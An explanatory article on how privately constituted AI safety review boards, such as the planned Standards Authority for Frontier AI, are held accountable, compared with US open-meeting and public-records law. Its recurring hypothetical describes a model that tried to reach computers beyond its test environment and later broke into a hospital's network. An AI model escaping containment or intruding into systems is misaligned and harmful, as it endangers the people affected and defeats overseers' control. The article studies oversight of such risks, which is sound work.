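# Accountability of Privately Constituted AI Safety Review Boards

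## What is a privately constituted AI safety review board?

A privately constituted AI safety review board, or private board for short, is a body set up by a company, an industry group or a contract to review whether AI systems are safe. A legislature, by contrast, creates a statutory public board. Its members hold public office, and the law sets their duties, often including what they must publish and when they must meet in public. AI companies already run or pay for several kinds of private board, including committees of their own directors and outside organisations that test their models. If a private board clears a dangerous system, the harm may fall on people who had no part in setting up the board. Those people usually have no right to read its findings, observe its deliberations or be heard by it. How far law or contract can give them these rights depends largely on what kind of body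 the board is.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most ambitious private board now in preparation is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning together. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site, Hassabis proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States lead a standards body for frontier AI instead of setting up a new federal agency. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he left the legal form open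 between a public-private partnership and a self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its own members.

Hassabis wanted the body to test the most powerful systems before their release. He expected the money to "likely mostly come from industry" because the work needs expensive staff and a great deal of computing power, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

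Most of what is public about the plan since then comes from one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published on 24 September, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) repeated the story in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but noted that her outlet had not verified it, so the details below are provisional.

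*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the fullest account of that article in another outlet, describes four tasks for SAFA. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors.

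The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, while 李 points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. FINRA is a loose model for the current plan, because the firms would still write rules for the industry but no agency would supervise them.

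A good deal remains undecided:

- Enforcement. No report sets out what SAFA could do to a company that breaks its rules.
- Testing. The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this, and some in the group think its resources fall short.
- Membership. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. They could come in later if their models crossed a capability threshold, and SAFA itself would draw up that threshold.
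- Leadership. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about the post of chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the group.

Competitors worry most about membership, because a body founded by three companies would decide which of their rivals to examine. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Coordination among rivals also raises antitrust questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier laboratories agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports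 that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called himself "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

SAFA does not appear to exist yet. Some aggregator sites announced a launch in early October 2026, but no established outlet had confirmed one by 4 December.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in a 2007 article as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Even an expert, honest and well-run body is not accountable in this sense if it doesn't have to explain itself to anyone.

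Suppose a company finishes a new model and sends its test results to a review board. In a few of the tests, the model tried to reach computers outside its test environment. The board's members discuss this for two days, accept the company's promise of closer monitoring, and clear the model for release. Six weeks later, while working for a customer, the model breaks into a hospital's network.

Until the release, the company is the actor and the board is the forum. The company explains its results, and the board's members question its staff and could refuse clearance. This relationship can itself be weak. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she names include a way to tell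 outsiders about a failed check and a requirement that the company fix the fault.

After the break-in, the board becomes the actor, and the forum is much harder to identify. The hospital will want to know why the members thought monitoring was enough. A private board's charter or contract determines whether the members have to give reasons, and whether they owe them to the hospital or only to the company. It also determines whether anyone can question them about what they knew, and whether any person or institution has the standing to conclude that they decided badly and to remove them or make them reopen the clearance as a result. Often only the company can ask the questions and impose the consequences, so the board is accountable, in Bovens's terms, to the party it exists to check.

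Making the board more independent of the company does not solve this. If the company can no longer dismiss the board's members or cut their budget, the members can judge its models more freely, but they may also lose the only forum that held them to account. Some other forum has to take the company's place, such as a regulator, a court, the members of an association or the public.

### Who creates a board, and who can dissolve it

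To understand what a body is, it is more useful to ask who created it and who can dissolve it than to go by its name, since a "board", a "council" and an "authority" may all have the same legal standing. Who can dissolve it matters because dissolution is the most drastic consequence anyone can impose on a body.

| Kind of body | Who creates it | Who can end it or its role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
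| Committee of a company's directors | The company's board of directors | Usually the same directors | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions about the company's models. |
| Outside body founded by one company | That company, through a charter, contract or trust | The company, unless the founding documents prevent it | Meta's Oversight Board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. |
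| Contracted assessor | Its own founders; an agreement gives it a role at the company | Either side can end the agreement, though the organisation survives | METR tests frontier models to which companies give it access. |
| Industry-wide body | A group of companies | Its members, by closing it or leaving | Four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. |
| Private body designated by the state | Private founders; a public agency gives it an official role | The agency can withdraw the role | California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that assess AI risk. |
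| Statutory public board | A legislature | The legislature | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power plants. |

Two older cases show that a company can close or bypass a board it created. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recounts that Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, because of strong opposition to some of the members chosen. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, which had worked for three years. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Later that year Axon announced a new council that would give feedback on a limited number of products.

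Google dissolved its council. Axon did not need to, because it could bypass its board. The board members' strongest response was to resign, which also ended their review. Both bodies advised on ethics, and neither had binding authority over the release of a frontier model, so these cases show that founders can dissolve or bypass such boards, but not how often they do. A founder can also limit its own power, as Meta did by making its Oversight Board's decisions binding on the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, is another attempt to do this.

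Separate legal status does not by itself make a board independent of the company. Schuett and colleagues distinguish internal boards from external ones, and a contract governs an external board's relationship with the company. How secure the board is depends on how long the contract runs, who can end it, and how the board is funded afterward.

A contracted assessor has little reason to fear dissolution, because it has other work and income, but it can lose its access to the company. Amodei addressed this in his September essay by committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. If it passed, the evaluator's presence would depend on a statute rather than the company's goodwill.

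Industry-wide bodies depend on several companies, which protects them from the displeasure of any one but also limits what they can ask of their members. McKay reports in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Forum in July 2023, and that it soon announced a $10 million fund for independent safety research. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new organisations like it may not solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes set them up to respond to public worry.

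A body can also move between rows of the table. With federal oversight, SAFA might have been a supervised private body, meaning a private organisation whose rules or decisions a public agency can review. The companies now plan SAFA as an industry-wide body, but a later law could still place it under an agency.

California is moving towards more public control. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline safety standards. Independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.

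### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

At the federal level the main document is a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

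1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being how far a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into technical systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
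3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The Accord's third commitment calls for a contracted assessor, and its fourth calls for a committee of directors. The companies also agree to meet regularly and develop common standards, which is work for an industry-wide body and overlaps with the plans for SAFA. The Accord thus joins three kinds of private board in a single chain. The engineers, the internal team and the outside auditor all report to the committee, but the Accord names no one for the committee to report to.

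The National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. It does not define who counts as an independent auditor, require reporting or oblige companies to publish the results. Nor does it tell the committee of directors what to do if an auditor finds something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. A company can therefore choose and pay its own reviewer, known as the company-pays model, and the public may have to rely on the company's own account of the outcome.

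Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes federal legislation. According to the agreement's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would work.

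The commitments now have deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a committee of directors review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has met some of these deadlines, but nothing in the reported timetable obliges the company to disclose whether its auditor found anything wrong.

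### Four tools of accountability

Legislatures have long experience of making public bodies explain themselves, and four of their tools could in principle apply to a private board.

The simplest form of accountability is for the board to publish its decisions, its reasons and perhaps the evidence behind them. In the imagined case, the hospital could read why the members accepted the promise of closer monitoring. The weakness is that whoever writes the document chooses what to include.

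An open-meeting law requires a public body to announce its meetings and deliberate in public unless an exemption applies, so outsiders can watch the members reach a decision. A reporter in the room might have heard a member object to the clearance, which a published summary could easily omit.

A complaint procedure lets someone outside the board initiate a review of its decision. The hospital could ask the board, or a separate body above it, to reconsider the decision, and could expect an answer. How well the procedure works depends largely on who may complain and whether the people who hear the complaint made the decision themselves.

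Access to records is a right to request documents that the board did not choose to publish. Public-records laws, also called freedom of information laws, give anyone this right against public bodies. If the hospital had the original test results, it could check the board's stated reasons against the evidence its members had.

All four tools face the objection, stronger in AI safety than in most fields, that full disclosure could cause some of the harm the review was meant to prevent. A test report may describe how to make a model break into a network or help with a weapon, and it may also contain trade secrets. Any workable rule therefore needs exemptions and someone other than the company to decide when they apply.

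The tools can also bring out an explanation and help outsiders question and judge it, but they do less to ensure that the board faces consequences, which is the last part of Bovens's definition. The hospital might learn exactly how the board went wrong and still see the same members clear the next model, unless someone has the power to replace them, overturn their decision or take away the board's role.

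## How do statutory public boards answer to the public?

In the United States, three federal laws give the public most of its access to public boards. The Government in the Sunshine Act covers meetings, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that only advise the government. Congress wrote all three for government bodies, and they rarely apply to private ones.

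To see how much these rights matter, suppose Congress, rather than the company, had created the board that cleared the model in the hospital example. The president appoints its five members, and the Senate confirms them.

### Open meetings under the Sunshine Act

The U.S. *Government in the Sunshine Act* (1976) covers an agency if two or more members head it jointly and the president appointed most of them with the Senate's consent. The imagined board qualifies, as do the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About 50 agencies qualify, according to a guide of the same name from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal agency that studies how other agencies work.

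The Sunshine Act doesn't cover agencies with a single head, so the model-testing office CAISI has no duty under the Act to deliberate in public. Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026), which Senator Mark Warner published in July, would have the Secretary of Commerce set up a board on AI risk inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A statute would create that board, but one director runs the institute, so the Act probably wouldn't apply unless Congress extended the law.

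A meeting takes place when enough members to act for the agency deliberate in a way that settles official business. If the imagined board needs three of its five members to act, no more than two can talk freely in private. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that members who gather only to receive information are not holding a meeting. In 2000 a federal appeals court accepted the NRC's rule that a discussion counts as a meeting once it is focused enough for members to form reasonably firm positions. The imagined board could therefore hear the company's briefing on its test results in private, but the Act would apply once members began to argue about whether to clear the model.

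The board must announce a meeting at least a week ahead, with the time, place and subject, whether it will be open, and an official to contact. A majority can shorten the notice by a recorded vote. The public may watch but has no right to speak. The board may close a session if it would probably involve one of ten things:

1. Classified information on national defence or foreign policy.
2. The agency's internal personnel rules.
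3. Information that another statute protects from disclosure.
4. Trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
5. An accusation of crime or a formal censure.
6. Personal details whose release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.
7. Law-enforcement records, if their release would do harm such as exposing a confidential source.
8. Regulators' reports on the condition of banks and other financial institutions.
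9. Information whose early release would feed financial speculation, endanger a financial institution or seriously frustrate a planned agency action.
10. Subpoenas, lawsuits, and the formal adjudication of particular cases.

None of these protects frank discussion as such, but the tenth could matter a great deal for AI. If Congress required a formal hearing before each clearance, the members could deliberate on the clearance in private.

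A board can close a meeting only if a majority of its whole membership votes to do so, without proxies, and its chief legal officer certifies that an exemption applies. Within a day of the vote, the board must publish how each member voted, a full written explanation and a list of the people it expects to attend. It must also keep a transcript or recording, or detailed minutes under some exemptions, and release whatever parts are not exempt.

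Anyone may sue over a Sunshine Act violation, normally within 60 days of the meeting, and the agency has to justify what it did. The judge in such a suit can read the transcript privately, order its release and forbid future violations, but cannot undo the board's decision. A court already reviewing the decision under another law can undo it, but ACUS reports that no court has ever reversed an agency's action because of a Sunshine Act violation.

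### Does openness drive deliberation elsewhere?

Critics of the Sunshine Act argue that board members stop deliberating as a group when they cannot meet privately. ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) largely supports this view. It found that members were reluctant to discuss certain important matters in the open, and that in some agencies they had turned to one-on-one conversations, messages through staff and exchanges of memoranda. This strengthened the staff and the chair and weakened the other members. It also undercut a main reason for having a board, which is that each member must defend a position to equals who may disagree.

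Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine* quotes a critic who describes commissioners' staffs negotiating with one another on their behalf, and members meeting in rotating pairs. Editor & Publisher's *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted* reports similar complaints from serving officials. Steven Wallman, a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and commissioners from other agencies wrote to ACUS that the Sunshine Act chilled "open and creative discussion of issues".

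Boards can also avoid meeting by using notational voting, in which members read the same papers and send in their votes separately. The courts have allowed this since 1978. In a survey of 32 agencies reported in *Government in the Sunshine Act* (Bull, 2014), 14 said they settled more than three-quarters of their matters this way.

The survey is good evidence that boards handle a lot of business outside public meetings, but weaker evidence that the Sunshine Act is the reason. Some of those matters are routine, and a board might have settled them in writing anyway. ACUS also conceded in 1984 that there was no accepted way to measure whether decisions had become better or worse.

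In 1995 a special ACUS committee proposed a trial of five to seven years in which members of some agencies could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, they would hold regular public meetings and stop using notational votes for important matters. ACUS closed temporarily soon afterwards, and its full assembly never considered the plan. Bull writes that by 2014 officials still had many of the same frustrations but said they could generally do their work.

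The objection is strongest for very small boards. On a three-member board, two members are a majority, so any substantive conversation between them can count as a meeting. This is a good reason to give an AI safety board built on this model at least five members.

In 1984, members of the public complained that agencies closed meetings on technical grounds, and that people who did attend often could not follow the discussion because they had not seen the papers. The 2014 recommendation asks agencies to post those papers in advance and to publish a summary of what they decide in closed sessions or by notational vote. A board could do both with little effort and without any change in the law.

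### California's Bagley-Keene Act

California law closes some of the gaps in federal law. The state's 1967 Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act covers its multi-member boards and commissions, including many advisory ones. A board must publish a specific agenda at least ten days ahead and generally may not act on anything else. It must also let the public comment on each item, whereas the federal Act only lets them watch.

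The largest difference is that California's Bagley-Keene Act forbids a majority of members to discuss the board's business outside meetings through a series of communications, directly or through intermediaries. On a five-member board, if member A talks to B and B then passes A's views to C, all three have broken the law, even though no more than two ever spoke at once. The act would often prohibit the rotating pairs and staff negotiations that critics describe at federal boards.

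The remedies are stronger too. A court can declare a decision void if the board broke the notice or open-meeting rules in making it, although the board may first try to correct the fault. A member who knowingly takes part in an unlawful meeting, intending to keep information from the public, commits a misdemeanour.

The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency debated AI-related rules on automated decision-making at public meetings before adopting them in 2025. Those rules were general, however, and a board examining one company's unreleased model would probably need to close far more of its meetings.

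### Records under the Freedom of Information Act

To get the test results that the members had in front of them, the hospital would use FOIA. Under the text in the U.S. Code, it would not have to show a special interest in the records. The request goes through several steps:

1. The hospital writes to the board and reasonably describes the records it wants.
2. The board has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. In unusual circumstances, such as a very large request, it can normally take ten more.
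3. If the board refuses, it must give reasons, and the hospital has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency. The agency has another 20 working days to answer the appeal.
4. If the appeal fails, the hospital can sue in a federal district court. The judge considers the matter afresh and may inspect the documents privately, and the agency has to justify its refusal.

If the board misses its deadline, the hospital can go to court without an appeal. Congress evidently expected many delays, since agencies must report each year how many requests took them more than 400 days.

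Of FOIA's nine exemptions, seven closely resemble exemptions in the Sunshine Act, and one covers geological data about wells. The remaining one, which has no equivalent in the Sunshine Act, protects internal memoranda that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. If a staff member argues against clearance in a memo, the board may be able to withhold an argument that the hospital would have heard at an open meeting. Board members who deliberate in writing instead of at meetings therefore come under a law that allows more secrecy.

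Even when an exemption applies to a document, the agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. It may withhold the rest only if it foresees harm from disclosure or another law forbids disclosure. A multi-member agency must also keep a public record of each member's final vote in every proceeding, so the hospital could find out which members voted for clearance even if they never met.

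### Controls other than openness

To have the clearance overturned, the hospital would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act's definitions cover nearly every federal authority outside Congress and the courts (U.S. Code, *Administrative Procedure Act*, 2024). To issue a binding testing standard, the board would usually have to publish a draft, invite written comments and explain the final version. Hospitals could use their comments to point out a weakness before the standard took effect.

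The same Act lets people harmed by a final decision ask a court to set it aside as unlawful, arbitrary or capricious. Judges check whether the board stayed within its powers, looked at the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, but they do not retest the model. The hospital would first have to show that the clearance caused its injury, which could be hard if other failures also contributed to the break-in.

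Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars an official from taking part in a matter that affects his or her own financial interests, or those of a spouse or employer, unless a waiver or exemption applies. A board member with a large holding in the AI company under review would have to sell the shares or step aside.

Inspectors general audit agencies from within, investigate waste and misconduct, and report to both Congress and the agency's leaders. Legal protections have not always kept them in their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

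Congress can cut a board's budget or attach conditions to it, and the president chooses members with the Senate's approval. These powers make a board answer to elected officials, but they also let those officials punish a board for findings they dislike. Some statutes therefore protect members. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. The Fed funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds. Caputo recommends similar protections for safety teams inside AI companies, but notes that courts have grown less willing to let Congress shield officials from the president since the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020.

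### An NTSB investigation from start to finish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is probably the most useful federal model for AI incidents. It investigates transport accidents and falls under the Sunshine Act. The president appoints its five members, and the Senate confirms them. The board cannot make rules or fine anyone. One of its cases involved an automated system that a company was testing among people who had not agreed to take part.

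On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, and the employee who was supposed to supervise it was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation and released a short preliminary report that May. The NTSB lets companies with technical knowledge help establish the facts, but it keeps them out of the analysis.

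In early November 2019 the NTSB opened the public docket, its file of evidence in the case. The docket held technical reports and interviews but no conclusions yet. Reporters could read that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

About two weeks later, on 19 November, the members met in public. The staff presented their analysis, and the members questioned them and voted on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. They named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Because the docket was already open, outsiders could compare these conclusions with the evidence, unlike visitors to many agencies'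 meetings in the early 1980s.

The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks, and to have experts review the applications. It asked an association of state motor-vehicle officials to tell other states about the crash. Finally, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and to evaluate them.

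US law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes the replies, judges whether each is acceptable, and lists the status of every recommendation in a public database. Companies and states have no comparable duty to reply, but the database also records when they don't.

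Five years after the meeting, the self-assessments were still voluntary. The NTSB can make a regulator explain publicly why it has not acted, and can keep the matter open for years, but it cannot make the regulator act. It also begins work after an accident, when there is less reason to keep the facts secret. A board that cleared AI models before release would have to publish its evidence while attackers might still be able to exploit the weaknesses it describes.

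### Advisory committees and the two Homeland Security boards

Many government boards on technology have even less power than the NTSB, because they only advise an official. The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most of them. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), a committee may not meet until it has filed a charter stating its purpose, its cost and the official it reports to. Its members' points of view must be fairly balanced, with safeguards against undue influence from special interests or from whoever appointed the members.

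A federal advisory committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and hold them in public. Interested people may speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. The committee must keep detailed minutes, which its chair certifies as accurate. A federal official must be present and can adjourn the meeting. Only the president or the agency head can close a session, in writing and on grounds the Sunshine Act allows. Most committees expire after two years unless renewed.

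On 21 February 2024, NIST announced that the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee would hold a three-hour online session on AI safety, open for anyone to watch, on 5 March (NIST, 2024).

The Act has weaknesses. It has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own, as ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers members who serve as special government employees, but generally not those who represent an interest group or industry. It is also unsettled whether the Act itself gives anyone a right to sue, so most challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act.

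Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security create advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The department used this power for two boards whose subjects are close to AI safety.

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. SC Media contrasted the board, which could only advise, with the NTSB, an independent agency empowered by Congress. Infosecurity Magazine's *DHS Creates Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas exempted the board from open-meeting rules because it would handle sensitive material, and that it was to publish its advice "whenever possible", with redactions. The board published substantial work, including a 2024 report that severely criticised Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers broke into government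 email. Outsiders could read its conclusions but had no right to watch its meetings or inspect its minutes.

In 2024 the department created the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) again cites the sensitivity of the subject as the reason for exempting the board from the Advisory Committee Act. Digital Watch's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft CEOs appointed to new federal AI advisory board* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the members. Civil-rights leaders and public officials also served. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation on Homeland Security* describes criticism that none of the 22 members represented open-source developers. Because of the exemption, critics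 could not invoke the Act's requirement of balance, and the public had no right under the Act to hear what the chief executives recommended about their own industry's products.

Both boards lost their members on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees to stop what his memo called the "misuse of resources". Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership for* names the AI board among those affected. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Huffman invited the members to reapply. On 12 March, however, the department gave notice that it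 was terminating its discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

Complying with the Advisory Committee Act would not have saved either board. Compliance would have given the public minutes and a charter, but the Act gives members no security of tenure. Some officials had seen the danger, and in *To establish the Cyber Safety Review Board, and for other purposes* (2023) DHS asked Congress to put the board into statute while keeping it inside the department. After the dismissals, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, repeated the call for legislation but wanted the board to be independent of the department.

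Republicans defended the decision on democratic grounds. Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said that the new leadership should get to decide the board's future, since the previous administration had chosen its members. He had a point, because voters can hold a president responsible for a board only if the president has some control over it. But an administration that can dismiss investigators halfway through a case can also prevent a finding that voters would need to judge that administration.

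A statute makes it harder for a president to remove board members but does not rule it out. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the NTSB, although the law allows the president to dismiss NTSB members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB kept working with its remaining members and staff, and it still had a legal duty to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no legal duty to investigate, and its investigation of Salt Typhoon stopped when its members left.

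## When do open-meeting and public-records laws reach a private board?

Open-meeting and public-records laws bind public bodies, so by default a private board has no duties under them. If a company's own review board cleared a model that later broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital could ask for the board's minutes, and the board could refuse without giving a reason. The hospital might obtain some documents by suing the company for damages, but only those relevant to the case, and a judge could order it to keep them confidential.

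Courts and legislatures have made exceptions. Some make particular documents public because a public agency has obtained them or paid for the underlying research. Others treat the private body itself as public because of the work it does, who founded it or how closely government controls it.

### Private records in federal hands

The main federal case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), arose from a dispute over diabetes drugs. A group of private doctors and scientists followed more than 1,000 patients for five to eight years. In 1970 the group reported that tolbutamide, one of the drugs studied, increased the risk of death from cardiovascular disease. Federal grants of about $15 million paid for the whole study. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the published results when it proposed warning labels for this class of drugs.

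Doctors who doubted the findings wanted to check the raw data, which ran to more than 55 million records. The research group refused, so the doctors requested the data under FOIA from the group's funder, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two.

The majority held that the research group was not a federal agency. Grants and ordinary oversight don't make a private organisation an agency without "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". The data were not the department's records, because an agency must create or obtain a document before FOIA applies to it. The department had a right to inspect the data and even to take permanent custody of them, but it had never used that right, and the Court would not force it to. Regulators had relied on the group's published reports, but that did not change the result.

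Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, would have asked how much a record matters to understanding a government decision and how closely the agency is tied to the record. Otherwise, he argued, agencies could keep important steps in their decisions secret by leaving the documents with private organisations. The majority worried about scale, because the government has a right of access to vast numbers of private papers, including taxpayers' records, and the institute that funded this study had some 18,000 research grants outstanding. The majority's rule is easier to apply, but it gives an agency that wants to avoid disclosure a reason not to take copies.

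Secrecy also damaged the study's credibility. When the FDA later withdrew phenformin, another drug the group had criticised, its commissioner agreed that the missing data cast considerable doubt on the study's reliability and based the decision mainly on other evidence.

If CAISI has a right to inspect an outside assessor's test logs but takes only a summary, then under *Forsham* the hospital could request the summary, subject to FOIA's exemptions, but not the logs. The answer is less clear if CAISI's staff read the logs on the assessor's computer without copying them, because the Court did not define what counts as obtaining a document. A Florida appeals court faced a similar question under state law in 2009. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, a private body that regulates college sport, had let a state university's lawyers read documents on a secure website. The court held that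 the university had received the documents, which made them public records.

### The exception for research data

Congress reversed part of *Forsham* in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research*, the Shelby Amendment required the White House budget office to make all data from federally funded research awards available through FOIA's procedures. The budget office's proposal, reproduced by the physics organisation AIP, cited *Forsham* as the reason FOIA did not already cover such data.

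The rule that came out of this is much narrower than Congress's wording. The original version left out for-profit companies, the National Academies explain, because the budget circular it amended applied only to non-profit institutions. Under the current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible property*, the holder of a federal award must supply data in response to a FOIA request only if:

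- the award funded the research that produced the data;
- a peer-reviewed journal published the findings, or an agency publicly cited them in developing a legally binding action; and
- the government used the findings to develop an action with the force of law.

Even then, the researchers can withhold trade secrets, commercial information, drafts, peer reviews and messages to colleagues. The agency may charge the requester for the cost of obtaining the data.

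An assessor paid by an AI company would fail the first condition. A university laboratory that tests models on a federal grant would meet it, but a request for its records could still fail the third. So far, federal work on AI testing has mostly produced voluntary guidance, which has no legal force.

### Private groups that advise the government

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers any committee "established or utilized" by the president or an agency to obtain advice. Read literally, "utilized" could cover many private boards, since officials may well ask them for their views on AI.

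The Supreme Court read the Federal Advisory Committee Act narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Since 1952, the Justice Department had asked a 14-member committee of the American Bar Association to rate possible federal judges. The committee kept its reports and votes confidential. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, asked for the committee's minutes and the names under consideration, and sued the department when the committee refused. Public Citizen, a consumer group, joined the suit.

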